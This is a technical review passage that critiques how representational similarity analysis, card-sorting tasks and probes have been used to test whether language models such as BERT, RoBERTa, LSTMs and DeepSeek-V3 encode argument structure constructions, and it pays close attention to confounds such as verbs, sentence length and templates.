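*Representational similarity analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini, 2008) proposed the method for neuroscience. A brain scanner measures activity in many small blocks of tissue, a computer model has artificial neurons, and nobody knows which block corresponds to which neuron. Comparing tables of distances avoids this problem because the brain's table and the model's table each have one row per stimulus. *Blackbox meets blackbox* (Abnar, Beinborn and colleagues, 2019) used such tables to compare the layers of four language models with one another and with human brain activity.

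The same method can compare a model with a grammatical description. In *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, Chrupała and Alishahi (2019) used 2,002 English sentences with hand-made parse trees, which show how phrases nest inside one another. They measured how similar two trees were by their shared fragments, after replacing every word with the same placeholder so that vocabulary in common wouldn't count. They then correlated these tree similarities with the similarities between the same sentences' representations in a 24-layer version of BERT, an untrained copy of it, and a "bag of words", which records word counts but not word order.

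| Sentence vector | Large shared fragments count for less | Large shared fragments count in full |
|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| Untrained BERT, best layer | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Trained BERT, best layer | 0.32 | 0.18 |

A bag of words contains no syntax, yet it gets more than half of BERT's score in the middle column, presumably because some words and sentence lengths tend to occur with particular structures. BERT's 0.32 in that column is therefore weaker evidence of syntax than its 0.18 in the last column, where neither baseline scores above zero. Baselines can be well below zero. In a separate test on arithmetic expressions, an untrained network had a correlation of −0.33 with the trees, so a trained network had learned more than its 0.53 suggests.

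Lepori and McCoy (2020), in *Picking BERT's Brain*, instead compared several hypotheses about one model. They used sentences such as "The doctors by the cars are ugly" to test whether BERT's final vector for "are" reflects the subject ("doctors") or the nearer noun ("cars"). They built a table for each hypothesis from GloVe vectors, which don't change with a word's context. One table combined the verb with the subject, another with the nearer noun, and a baseline with a random noun from outside the sentence. The scores were 0.524 for the subject, 0.478 for the nearer noun and 0.440 for the random noun. Only the differences between these scores are informative, because all three tables include the verb, which raises even the random noun's score.

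They also tested BERT's vector for the whole sentence, taken from its special first token. For transitive sentences such as "The person moves a lamp", the verb's table had a correlation of 0.301, compared with 0.185 for the object's and 0.113 for the subject's. The verb had the highest correlation in all four sentence types they tested. This makes the verb the strongest alternative explanation to the construction, but each test used a single sentence pattern and so couldn't compare the two directly.

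More recently, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, applied simple 0/1 tables to the starting vectors of words in Pythia and another model, OLMo. They compared one table, which groups verbs by the arguments they take, with random groups of the same number and sizes. The correlations with grammatical tables peaked about 15% of the way through training. The starting vectors therefore contain information about which patterns a verb appears in before any layer has processed the sentence. If most of the ditransitives in a study use verbs of giving, a construction table could correlate with the model's distances because of the verbs alone.

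### Making construction and verb compete

One remedy is to use every verb in every construction, as Bencini and Goldberg did. This balances the design, but the construction table and the verb table are still correlated. With two verbs, two constructions and one sentence for each combination, there are six pairs of sentences. Two pairs share only a construction, two share only a verb and two share neither, so pairs that share a construction always have different verbs.

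The average entry in each table is 2/3, and both entries are 1 for a third of the pairs. The correlation between the tables is therefore

$$r_{CV}=\frac{\tfrac13-\left(\tfrac23\right)^2}{\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac13}=-0.5$$

With four verbs and four constructions, 24 of the 120 pairs of sentences share a construction, 24 share a verb and 72 share neither. The entries in each table average 0.8, and both tables have a 1 for 60% of the pairs, so the correlation between the tables is (0.6 − 0.8²)/(0.8 × 0.2), or −0.25. With k verbs and k constructions, it is −1/k.

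A model that grouped sentences only by verb would thus have a construction score of −0.5 in the small design, as though it were pushing sentences with the same construction apart. The overlap can also hide a construction completely. Suppose the four sentences lie at the corners of a rectangle, where changing the construction moves a sentence by 1 and changing the verb moves it by 2:

| Pairs of sentences | Construction table | Verb table | Distance in the model |
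|---|---|---|---|
| Same verb, different construction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same construction, different verb | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Different verb and construction | 1 | 1 | 2.24 |

The constructions lie on opposite sides of the rectangle, so the model separates them perfectly. But the Spearman correlation between the model's distances and the construction table is exactly 0, while for the verb table it is 0.87.

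Partial correlation fixes this. It measures how far two tables agree once a third has explained as much of each as it can:

$$r_{DC\cdot V}=\frac{r_{DC}-r_{DV}\,r_{CV}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{DV}^2)(1-r_{CV}^2)}}$$

For the rectangle, the numerator is 0 − 0.87 × (−0.5), or 0.43, and the denominator is also 0.43, so the partial correlation for construction is 1. Even a balanced design therefore needs the partial analysis, at least when it is small. With ten sentences for each of the four combinations, some pairs share both verb and construction, and the correlation between the verb and construction tables shrinks from −0.5 to about −0.03.

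Another way to remove the verb's effect is to leave out every pair of sentences that shares a verb. In the four-by-four design this leaves 96 pairs, 24 with the same construction and 72 with different ones, and the verb table is 1 for all of them. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, used the same idea on toy languages. They trained small models to give the correct label, such as "red circle", for inputs describing coloured shapes. One hypothesis table gave the number of attributes two inputs shared, and the other gave only whether their labels matched. The two tables have a correlation of about 0.71, since inputs with the same label share both attributes. The models' distances followed the shared attributes early in training and the labels later. The early pattern remained when Zhao and colleagues excluded pairs with the same label, so matching labels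 weren't causing it.

With more than two rivals, regression is more convenient:

$$D_{ij}=\beta_0+\beta_C C_{ij}+\beta_V V_{ij}+\beta_L L_{ij}+\beta_T T_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

$L_{ij}$ could be the difference in length between two sentences, and $T_{ij}$ the difference in topic, perhaps estimated from GloVe vectors. Each coefficient measures what its table contributes beyond the others. *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations* (2026), which compares a GPT model with brain activity during language learning, includes one control table for stimulus length and another from an untrained GPT given the same inputs. An untrained model would also be a useful control for constructions, because its distances reflect the words and the network's design but not training.

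Regression can't separate two explanations if the test sentences confound them. On Bencini and Goldberg's cards, only the ditransitives and resultatives match in length. The construction table therefore correlates at 0.57 with the table of length differences, and a model that encoded only length would get that score.

Adding a 0/1 table for "same length" to the regression is of limited help, because 80 of the 96 pairs of cards with different constructions also differ in length. The other 16 each consist of a ditransitive and a resultative. In a regression on these two tables alone, the construction coefficient is exactly the average distance in those 16 pairs minus the average distance between cards with the same construction. The result would therefore provide evidence only about how the model treats ditransitives and resultatives, not about the other two constructions.

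### Correlated features and dependent pairs

Researchers can only control for alternative explanations they have thought of. In a German study, participants repeatedly picked the odd word out of a small set, and the experimenters correlated the resulting similarities with those in language models. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) attributes much of the agreement to concreteness, which separates words like "table" from words like "justice", although the task never mentioned it. Apparent agreement about a construction could also come from another property. Ditransitives usually mention a person who receives something, so a model that grouped sentences by how many people they mention would also tend to group ditransitives together. Nili and colleagues call explaining some of the variation "a very low bar" because many different tables can do it, and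 they recommend comparing a range of tables.

Significance testing is also complicated because the pairs aren't independent. Each of the 16 cards appears in 15 of the 120 pairs, so one odd sentence changes 15 distances. A standard test would treat the distances as 120 separate observations and exaggerate the evidence.

The usual solution is a permutation test that shuffles the item labels and rebuilds the hypothesis table each time. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* does this 10,000 times to compare people's judgements of objects with activity in their visual cortex. The researcher has to shuffle the sentence labels rather than individual table entries, because shuffling entries would destroy the dependence between them that the test has to allow for.

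For constructions, it makes sense to shuffle the labels only among sentences with the same verb, which leaves any effect of the verb in place. Shuffling the 16 cards this way can produce 13,824 different construction tables, which is enough for the test. The two-by-two design can produce only two, so its p-value can't be lower than 0.5, however well the constructions separate.

Shuffling labels tests whether a table is related to the model's distances at all. It can't test whether the construction table fits better than the verb table, because it simulates data unrelated to the table rather than data that both tables fit equally well. Nili and colleagues suggest resampling the stimuli for that comparison. Lepori and McCoy did something similar, drawing 100 random samples of 200 sentences and counting how often one hypothesis fit better than another. But their corpora for the verb experiment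 had fewer than 1,900 sentences each, so a typical sentence was in about 11 samples. Because of this overlap, their p-values below 0.001 probably overstate how certain the result is, though it is reassuring that the hypotheses ranked in the same order for two different sentence patterns.

### Sentences with the same parts of speech in DeepSeek-V3

Most of this work uses small models, but Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, used a method closely related to RSA to study DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They used other language models to write about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" is paired with "A clever fox hid behind a bush". The sentences had 6 to 10 words and followed 96 part-of-speech sequences, and the two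 sentences in a pair shared about 10% of their words on average.

Their measure compares neighbourhoods instead of correlating whole tables. Suppose the nearest neighbour of the traveler sentence, among all the originals, is a sentence about a sailor. The measure checks how near the sailor's twin is to the fox sentence, ranking all the twins by distance. It then repeats this for every sentence and in the opposite direction. If $r^{A}_{ij}$ is the rank of sentence $j$ among the neighbours of sentence $i$ in set $A$, and $N$ is the number of sentences in each set, then

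$$\text{Similarity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}+\sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

The score is about 0 for unrelated sets and close to 1 if the nearest neighbours always match. A high score requires only that the neighbourhoods of the traveler and the fox correspond, so the two can be far apart.

When Acevedo and colleagues represented each sentence by its last six token vectors joined end to end, the similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. When they averaged the token vectors instead, it was lower but still above 0.4. Randomly matched sentences had a similarity of about 0. A similarity of 0.7 puts the matching neighbour about 300th out of 2,000 on average, and 0.4 puts it about 600th, compared with 1,000th by chance. If the vectors encoded only the part-of-speech sequence, the similarity would be above 0.95. The syntactic signal is clear, but much else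 affects which sentences are neighbours.

The drop from 0.7 to 0.4 matters for research on constructions because researchers usually average the token vectors, which discards word order. But the higher figure may partly reflect parts of speech rather than syntax. Twins have the same part of speech at every position, so their joined vectors could match position by position if each token's vector merely encoded its own part of speech. That would also explain why the similarity is already high in the earliest layers. Twins also always have the same number of words, and none of the controls isolates the effect of length.

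Acevedo and colleagues next tried to remove the syntax. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same part-of-speech sequence, expecting the different meanings to cancel out, and called the result a syntactic centroid. From each sentence vector $X$ they then removed the part that points in the direction of its centroid $S$:

$$X'=X-\frac{X\cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

This greatly reduced the similarity between twins. Using the centroid of an unrelated sequence generally reduced it less, although it had an unexpectedly strong effect on the joined vectors in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues don't explain. They also made semantic centroids by averaging the vectors of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing these strongly reduced the similarity between English sentences and their paraphrases.

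Removing the semantic centroids hardly changed the similarity between syntactic twins, but removing the syntactic centroids noticeably reduced the similarity between paraphrases. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that a sentence keeps its grammatical structure when its meaning is removed, but loses part of its meaning, such as which noun goes where in relation to the verb, when its syntax is removed. Construction grammarians would expect the drop in similarity between paraphrases, since they hold that a syntactic pattern contributes meaning of its own.

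The asymmetry may not be robust, however. The test on twins used joined tokens and the test on paraphrases used averaged ones, so the results come from different kinds of sentence vector. Another of their experiments also provides evidence against it. Removing the syntactic centroid made a sentence's true paraphrase more likely to be among the three most similar candidates, raising the rate from 85% to 90% at the best layer. The rate also rose in two smaller models, Qwen2 and Gemma 3.

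They also trained a linear classifier to identify each sentence's part-of-speech sequence from its vector. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 10% when they removed the syntactic centroid. This drop doesn't show that the information was gone, because they had trained the classifier only on intact vectors. Each vector lost the direction for its own sequence, so a new classifier might even identify the sequence from the missing direction.

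Two sentences can have the same part-of-speech sequence but different constructions. "Sam baked Pat a cake" and "Sam called Pat a fool" have identical sequences, but only the first is a ditransitive, because the second doesn't describe giving Pat anything. Likewise, "Pat threw the keys onto the roof" and "Pat noticed the keys on the roof" share a sequence, but only the first describes caused motion. Acevedo and colleagues give a similar pair, in which "with a spoon" describes how someone ate a mango but "in the plot" specifies which twist someone liked. When they checked samples by hand, they found that each sequence in their data usually had one syntactic structure. Sentences with the same structure can still differ in what the pattern means, though. Sentences can also share a construction but have different sequences. "She told him the story" and "Chris threw Linda the pencil" are both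 ditransitives, but they wouldn't count as twins because one has pronouns where the other has names.

No published study appears to have applied RSA directly to argument structure constructions in a language model, testing whether a construction table fits the model's distances better than tables for verb, length and topic. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* uses cluster measures, probes and an analysis of attention instead. The closest test is the sorting experiment by Li and colleagues, who compared the distances between sentences that share a construction with the distances between sentences that share a verb.

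## Sorting sentences by construction or by verb

Li and colleagues gave language models a version of Bencini and Goldberg's card-sorting task. Their main finding is that most of the models grouped sentences more by construction than by verb. They describe this as the first evidence for argument structure constructions in language models, and later work builds on it. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues read the finding as support for the constructionist side of the argument about verbs. It probably holds for the sentences Li and colleagues used, but those sentences contain most of the surface cues that make the human experiment hard to interpret.

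### From cards to vectors

Sixteen sentences are too few for statistics on a model, because a model produces the same output for them every time. Li and colleagues therefore wrote templates to generate 1,000 sets of 16. For each set, they randomly drew four verbs from ten that fit all four constructions ("cut", "hit", "get", "kick", "pull", "punch", "push", "slice", "tear" and "throw"). They filled in names, objects and endings to suit each verb, trying not to repeat words across sentences with the same construction. Some of the resulting sentences are odd, such as "Adam cut Paul the tree" and "Michael kicked the wall into the house", both from one set.

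The models were RoBERTa, trained on about 30 billion words, and scaled-down versions called MiniBERTas. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had trained the MiniBERTas on 1 million to 1 billion words of Wikipedia and e-books.

For each sentence, Li and colleagues averaged the token vectors at the second-to-last layer. They then used agglomerative clustering to merge the 16 sentence vectors by Euclidean distance until four groups remained. The groups could be of any size. They don't say how they measured the distance between groups, a choice that can change the result.

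### Counting the moves

The score is the same as in the human task, namely how many sentences would have to change groups to reach a pure sort. For constructions, this is

$$\mathrm{CDev}=16-\max_{\pi}\sum_{g=1}^{4} n_{g,\pi(g)}$$

Here $n_{g,c}$ is the number of sentences in group $g$ that have construction $c$, and $\pi$ pairs each group with a different construction. There are 24 possible pairings, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the one that leaves the most sentences in their original groups. The verb deviation, VDev, is the same calculation with verbs in place of constructions.

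As with the cards, a perfect construction sort has a CDev of 0 and a VDev of 12. Neither score can be higher than 12, because the best pairing leaves at least four sentences in place. The average over the 24 pairings is exactly four, and the best pairing can't be below the average.

Most real sorts are mixed. In this invented example, the letters show which group each sentence belongs to:

| Verb | Transitive | Ditransitive | Caused-motion | Resultative |
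|---|---|---|---|---|
| cut | B | C | A | D |
| get | D | B | A | C |
| kick | C | D | A | B |
| slice | B | C | A | D |

Group A contains all the caused-motion sentences and nothing else, while B, C and D each mix the other three constructions. The best pairing keeps four sentences in A and two in each of the others, so CDev is 6. Every group has one sentence per verb, so VDev is 12. By Li and colleagues' standard, this is a clear preference for construction, but the model has separated only one of the four constructions, and it could have done so by detecting "into" and "onto".

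A preference for construction is therefore a much weaker result than a CDev near 0. The comparison is fair, since random sorts have the same CDev and VDev on average, but a preference shows only that construction predicts the groups better than the verb does. The sentences might still not form real clusters, which a silhouette score could have helped to check.

Uneven groups can distort the comparison too. Suppose three caused-motion sentences are each put in their own group and the other 13 sentences form one big group. Only caused-motion sentences have been singled out, but the sort's CDev is 11 and its VDev is 9, so it counts as a preference for the verb. This happens because the three isolated sentences have different verbs, so each can start a separate verb group, and the big group keeps all four sentences with the fourth verb. Li and colleagues don't report group sizes, so it's hard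 to know whether this affected any of their models.

### The effect of more training text

Only the model trained on the least text deviated less from the verb sort than from the construction sort. With ten million words of training text, the result was already reversed, and the gap in favor of construction grew with more text. Li and colleagues report that all the differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

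The table combines their result with model details from the MiniBERTas' documentation, nyu-mll's *RoBERTa Pretrained on Smaller Datasets*. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between when it fills a gap. The ranges cover the three published models of each size.

| Training text (words) | Layers | Parameters | Perplexity | Closer to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 6 | 45 million | 134–153 | Verb sort |
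| 10 million | 12 | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | Construction sort |
| 100 million | 12 | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | Construction sort |
| 1 billion | 12 | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | Construction sort |
| 30 billion (RoBERTa) | 12 | 125 million | – | Construction sort |

The reversal coincides with a change in network size. Warstadt and colleagues used smaller networks for small training sets to prevent overfitting, so the only model closer to the verb sort has half as many layers as the others. It also predicts words very poorly. These results can't establish whether a 12-layer model trained on 1 million words would also have sorted by verb. The rise from 10 million to 1 billion words is better evidence that training text matters, because those models are all the same size.

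Ten verbs allow only 210 different selections of four, so the 1,000 sets reuse each selection about five times, always with the same four sentence patterns. The p-values therefore show only that the result would hold for more sentences from these templates, not that it would hold for differently worded sentences.

Li and colleagues also plotted the vectors of Bencini and Goldberg's original sentences in two dimensions. They saw strong clustering by construction in RoBERTa and none in the 1-million-word model, and called the effect "unclear" in the 100-million-word model. Two-dimensional plots can hide clusters, but these results are consistent with the concern that a model can count as preferring construction without forming clean groups.

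Li and colleagues compare the overall trend to the one Liang found among Chinese learners of English. But the tasks differ, because Bencini and Goldberg asked people to sort sentences by overall meaning, whereas the distance between two averaged vectors reflects everything the model encodes about the sentences, including their form.

### Is 10 million words early?

Li and colleagues conclude that argument structure constructions are about as easy to learn as other grammar. They cite *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020), who trained classifiers on the hidden states of the same family of models. Zhang and colleagues estimated that about 10 million words were enough for 90% of the improvement on syntactic tasks, and they put the amount human learners get at roughly 10 to 100 million words. Performance on a test of commonsense knowledge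 improved substantially only between 1 billion and 30 billion words.

The timing is similar, though Zhang and colleagues measured whether a classifier could recover a feature and Li and colleagues measured which feature dominated the distances. As the example with one informative dimension in 768 showed, a classifier can recover a feature long before that feature dominates the distances.

Li and colleagues also say that their result agrees with Warstadt and colleagues' finding that more training text moves models from surface features towards linguistic ones. I think the agreement is weaker than it sounds.

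The researchers gave each model extra training on sentences in which a linguistic feature always coincided with a surface feature. For example, every sentence whose main verb ended in "-ing" also had "the" before "a". They then tested each model on sentences where the two features conflicted, to see which one it had learned. Only the model trained on 30 billion words favoured the linguistic feature with any consistency, and even that model often used the surface one. The models trained on 10 million to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature.

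Models from this same family grouped sentences by construction in Li and colleagues' task. If they rely on surface features when linguistic features are also available, their construction groups may depend on surface features too. This is only suggestive, because the sorting task involves no extra training. Most of the models also relied little on sentence length and used the linguistic feature instead, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. They relied far more on capitalisation and, to a lesser extent, on particular words and word order.

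### Cues in the templates

The example set in Li and colleagues' appendix has the same sentence lengths as Bencini and Goldberg's cards, along with several other regularities:

| Construction | Example | Words | Names | Uses of "the" | Last word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | Thomas kicked the box | 4 | 1 | 1 | Noun |
| Ditransitive | Adam cut Paul the tree | 5 | 2 | 1 | Noun |
| Caused-motion | Jack got the fridge onto the elevator | 7 | 1 | 2 | Noun |
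| Resultative | John sliced the book apart | 5 | 1 | 1 | "apart", "open" or "stuck" |

As with the sentences on the cards, length and the presence of a second name are enough to tell the four constructions apart. "The" is the third word in every construction except the ditransitive, where it is the fourth. Only the caused-motion sentences contain a preposition.

Some sentences with the same construction also share words. Two of the four caused-motion sentences contain "onto" and the other two contain "into", while two of the four resultatives end in "apart". The nouns and names are better controlled. For example, "ball" appears once in each construction, each time with a different verb, so it favours neither way of sorting.

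Part of a sort by construction requires no knowledge of syntax, because word frequencies alone can group the four caused-motion sentences in the example set. If each sentence is represented only by the proportion of its words that are "the", "sliced", "ball" and so on, ignoring word order and punctuation, any two caused-motion sentences are at most 0.45 apart, while all other pairs, including those that share a verb, are at least 0.46 apart. The algorithm's first three merges then put the four caused-motion sentences together, whether it measures the distance between groups by nearest members, farthest members or the average. However, the margin is tiny, and RoBERTa's vectors are not word counts.

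The 1-million-word model is the best evidence that these cues don't explain the whole result. It processed the same sentences, with the same lengths and prepositions, but its result was still closer to the verb sort. The cues therefore don't automatically produce a construction sort, and something about the larger, better-trained models must make a difference. That could be knowledge of constructions, or a better encoding of parts of speech or of whether a sentence has a path phrase. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

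Li and colleagues tested one other possible artefact, anisotropy. They standardized the vectors using a sample of the British National Corpus and repeated the sorting, and the results were essentially unchanged. A few dominant dimensions are therefore unlikely to explain the results. The test doesn't address cues that are spread over many dimensions, and a preposition could easily be such a cue.

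They discuss prepositions as a possible confound only for a second experiment, which uses nonsense sentences. In the doctoral thesis that includes the sorting study, *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, Li (2022) argues that tests based on linguistic theory let researchers control for biases and eliminate shortcuts. That is a good reason to use templates, but these templates do not eliminate the shortcuts.

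### German, Italian and Spanish

For three other languages, Li and colleagues used the sentences from the human experiments. They tested mBERT, a version of BERT trained on many languages, and a single-language model for each language. In each language, both models' sorts were closer to a sort by construction than to a sort by verb, whereas the human results were mixed.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that these results carry no statistical weight. Each language has only one set of 16 sentences, so each model produces a single pair of scores, and there is no way to estimate how much the scores would vary with other sentences. The agreement between the two models for each language adds little evidence, because both sorted the same 16 sentences.

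The Spanish set has especially strong cues to the construction. All four sentences about accidents begin with "A", a name and "se le", and all four ditransitives have "le" before the verb and "a" before the second name. Only the sentences about general properties are in the present tense. The verbs also change form between patterns ("rompió", "rompieron", "rompe"), so a shared verb is less visible than in the English set, where "got" keeps the same form.

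The Italian set is a harder test in one respect. "Carlo dà una mela a Maria" (Carlo gives Maria an apple) counts as a transfer and "Luca dà una spinta a Franco" (Luca gives Franco a push) counts as caused motion, although the two have the same form. A model would need to use meaning to separate them for the right reason. More pairs like this would make a much better experiment than the English templates.

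### Assessments and replications

The position paper *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* (2023) interprets the sorting study favourably, arguing that because the sentences had no lexical overlap, the preference for sorting by construction "must be due to" recognition of a shared pattern. This doesn't follow, because the example set does have some lexical overlap, and even sentences with none can share a length, a second name or a word order. Such a shared pattern is much less than a construction, which also has a meaning.

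The paper's more general criticisms are stronger. Linguists' favourite constructions, including these four, tend to have unusually clear meanings, so they aren't a representative sample. Generated sentences make it easier to control vocabulary, but they are less natural than sentences from a corpus and more prone to accidental correlations. Studies also use such different criteria for evidence that their results are hard to combine. Li and colleagues' evidence is that sentences cluster more by construction than by verb, a criterion used in no other study the paper reviews.

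It also takes earlier research as evidence that models recognise the structure of constructions, but finds no good evidence that they understand the meaning. Li and colleagues go further, saying that models consider sentences with the same construction "more semantically similar". Their sorting experiment measures only how close the sentences' vectors are, and vectors can be close because the sentences have a similar form.

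Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the four-by-four sort on a newer or larger model. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, compare the sort to a task they gave GPT-4, which was to pick three sentences out of six. But all six sentences in each set had the same construction, so the task couldn't show whether GPT-4 sorts by construction or by verb. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* uses sentences from fiction instead of templates, though with different measures. It reports the clearest separation in layers 4 to 7 of BERT's 12, which suggests that the second-to-last layer, which Li and colleagues used, may not have been the best choice.

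## Where in the network constructions separate

Li and colleagues measured distances at one layer of each model. Other researchers measured the separation of constructions at every layer and found the greatest separation in different places. In a small LSTM, it is greatest in the last hidden layer. In BERT, the separation for the special token that begins every input is greatest in layer 2 with one set of sentences and in layer 4 with another. For other tokens, it can peak as late as layer 12.

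Ramezani and colleagues produced both the LSTM result and the first BERT result, and they describe the dataset the same way in both papers. If the sentences follow their templates, someone who knew no English could identify every construction by counting the words and checking whether the fourth is "the" or "a". This makes it hard to tell whether the clusters reflect constructions at all.

### A small LSTM

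Ramezani and colleagues had GPT-4 write 500 sentences for each of the four constructions in Bencini and Goldberg's sorting task. They then trained a small network to predict the next word, using only those 2,000 sentences and no construction labels. The first of its four layers looks up a vector for each word, the next two are LSTM layers, and the last gives a probability for every possible next word.

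The constructions separated to some extent in all four layers. Separation increased up to the second LSTM layer and then fell slightly at the output. Two-dimensional plots and the GDV showed the same pattern, although the paper gives the GDVs only as a graph. The transitive and ditransitive clusters stayed close together, which Ramezani and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network captures the similarity between the two constructions.

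The separation in the first layer calls for caution, because that layer looks up each word on its own and can't reflect how the words combine. The separation there must come from something simpler, such as which words the sentences contain, where those words appear or how many there are.

Ramezani and colleagues represented words by arbitrary ID numbers instead of vectors from an already trained model. They argue that this keeps meaning out, so the network can learn only from structure and word position. It keeps out whatever other models have learned about "gave", but "gave" still has its own number, and if the word occurs mostly in ditransitives, the network can use that number to identify them. They also don't describe a separate test set, so the clusters may not extend to sentences the network hasn't seen.

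### Five tokens in BERT

The BERT study uses the standard 12-layer model. Instead of averaging all the tokens, Ramezani and colleagues analysed five of them separately. Their GDVs, which they again plot without listing, have a different profile for each token:

| Token | Clustering in the starting vectors | Clustering across the 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Special first token | Minimal | Clearest in layer 2, weaker in layers 5 to 7, then slightly stronger |
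| First determiner | Intermediate | Roughly constant |
| Subject | Intermediate | Roughly constant |
| Verb | Intermediate | Improves steadily up to layer 12 |
| Object | None | Improves markedly from layer 5 and peaks in layer 10 |

By layer 10, the object clusters about as well as the special token does in layer 2. Linear probe accuracy varies much less, staying above 90% for all five tokens from layer 2 on (guessing would give 25%). The paper is inconsistent about whether this starts in layer 1 or layer 2, apparently because some passages count the starting vectors as layer 1, but either way the probes can tell the constructions apart after one or two layers.

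The GDV indicates intermediate clustering for the first determiner's starting vectors, but the probe did no better than chance on them. If the vectors clustered by construction, the probe should have done better. The probe's result is more believable because nearly all the example sentences begin with "The", and the same word in the same position always has the same starting vector. Ramezani and colleagues write in one passage that they fine-tuned BERT on their dataset, and in another that they used it without fine-tuning. The second passage describes the actual analysis, so it is probably correct. The difference matters because fine-tuning on construction labels could have created the clusters.

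### What word counts can explain

The first prompts Ramezani and colleagues gave GPT-4 were loose ("Generate 500 transitive sentences") and produced varied sentences such as "She gave me her new dress". To gain more control, they then asked for a consistent number of words in each role. The new ditransitives included "The manager offered employees bonuses" and "The baker made friends cupcakes". Every construction ended up with its own template:

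| Construction | Words | Fourth word | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitive | 5 | Determiner | The baker baked a cake |
| Ditransitive | 5 | Noun | The teacher gave students homework |
| Caused-motion | 8 | Determiner | The cat chased the mouse into the garden |
| Resultative | 7 | Determiner | The chef cut the cake into slices |

All the eight-word sentences are caused-motion and all the seven-word sentences are resultative. Among the five-word sentences, those with a determiner in fourth place are transitive and the rest are ditransitive. Ditransitives can also have a determiner there, as in "The teacher gave the students homework", but the template excludes that sentence.

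To see how much these cues could contribute, suppose we replace each hidden state with two numbers, the sentence's word count and a 1 or 0 for whether the fourth word is a determiner. If every sentence follows its template, the GDV of these vectors is about −0.76, close to the limit of −0.82 for four equal classes. We should therefore expect distinct clusters from a system that encodes these two cues, whether or not it has learned anything else about English.

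Ramezani and colleagues padded the shorter sentences with copies of a dummy token to match the longest, but the LSTM's input still contains a length cue because the number of dummy tokens indicates the original length. By the templates, a transitive or ditransitive sentence gets three dummy tokens, a resultative gets one and a caused-motion sentence gets none. The length cue could also explain why the transitive and ditransitive clusters lie close together, since those are the two constructions with the same length.

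The LSTM has probably learned to distinguish the four templates, because doing so helps it predict the next word. After "The chef cut the cake", for example, the template affects whether the sentence is likely to end or continue with "into". But training included only one template per construction, so nothing in it required the network to distinguish the construction from the template, and neither the GDV nor a plot can show which it learned.

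In BERT, information about sentence length could reach every token in the first layer. BERT adds a position vector to each token's starting vector, so the eighth word's vector encodes its position, and every other token can use that information in the first layer. This fits the early peak for the special token and the sudden jump in probe accuracy. It also explains how a probe can identify the construction from the word "The" at the start of a sentence.

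The special-token probe's mistakes count slightly against the idea that length explains everything. The probe mostly confused transitives with resultatives, which differ by two words under the templates, while a system that only counted words should have had more trouble telling transitives from ditransitives. Ramezani and colleagues point out that removing "blue" from "The artist painted the wall blue" makes it a transitive. But elsewhere in the paper they describe the overlap as mainly between ditransitives and resultatives.

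### Do the authors' checks help?

Ramezani and colleagues offer several replies to the concern that differences in sentence structure might produce the clusters. One is that they compared equivalent tokens across constructions, such as subjects with subjects. But BERT's layers mix information from the whole sentence into each token's vector, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of sentence structure. For the same reason, finding that several tokens cluster by construction isn't independent evidence, because a difference in sentence length could affect all of them.

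They also kept the structure as uniform as possible within each construction. In the LSTM paper they argue that, because every sentence follows a strict template, differences in the hidden states must come mainly from the construction. I think this uniformity weakens their argument, because it makes any difference between the templates a perfect cue to the construction. Transitives of five, seven and eight words would have been much more useful.

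In their most interesting reply, they randomised the sentence structures within each construction, and the clusters became much worse. They give no numbers. More importantly, we would expect this result under either explanation. If BERT had grouped the sentences by surface structure, scrambling that structure should also have damaged the clusters. A more informative experiment would keep the construction and vary the surface structure.

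Verbs are another problem. The probes performed above chance even on the starting vectors of subjects, verbs and objects, before any layer had mixed in context, so the words alone carry some information about the construction. Ramezani and colleagues accept that "give" is highly specific to the ditransitive in their data and that such words may have helped the probes. They consider this compatible with their claims, because people probably use the same cues. Even if people do, recognising a ditransitive from "give" doesn't require knowledge of a pattern that exists apart from its verbs. This concern applies especially to the special token, since Lepori and McCoy found that its final vector follows the verb more closely than the subject or object.

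The paper's table of word frequencies, included as a check on lexical bias, counts parts of speech rather than individual words, so it can't show whether half the ditransitives contain "gave". The table also doesn't match the dataset, since it lists 208 verbs per construction where there should be 500, and three nouns for every transitive verb where the template has two.

Ramezani and colleagues criticise Li and colleagues for using templates that made clustering simpler. Ramezani's sentences make more sense than Li's "Adam cut Paul the tree", but they are at least as uniform. Li's sorting experiment also used the same verbs in all four constructions, an advantage that Ramezani's dataset lacks.

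### Sentences from fiction

Length should be a less reliable cue in a more natural set of sentences. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu took 800 sentences, 200 per construction, from the fiction sections of two large corpora, one British and one American, and checked them all by hand. They dropped the transitive and added the "way" construction, as in "He fought his way to the top", in which the verb describes how someone makes progress along a path.

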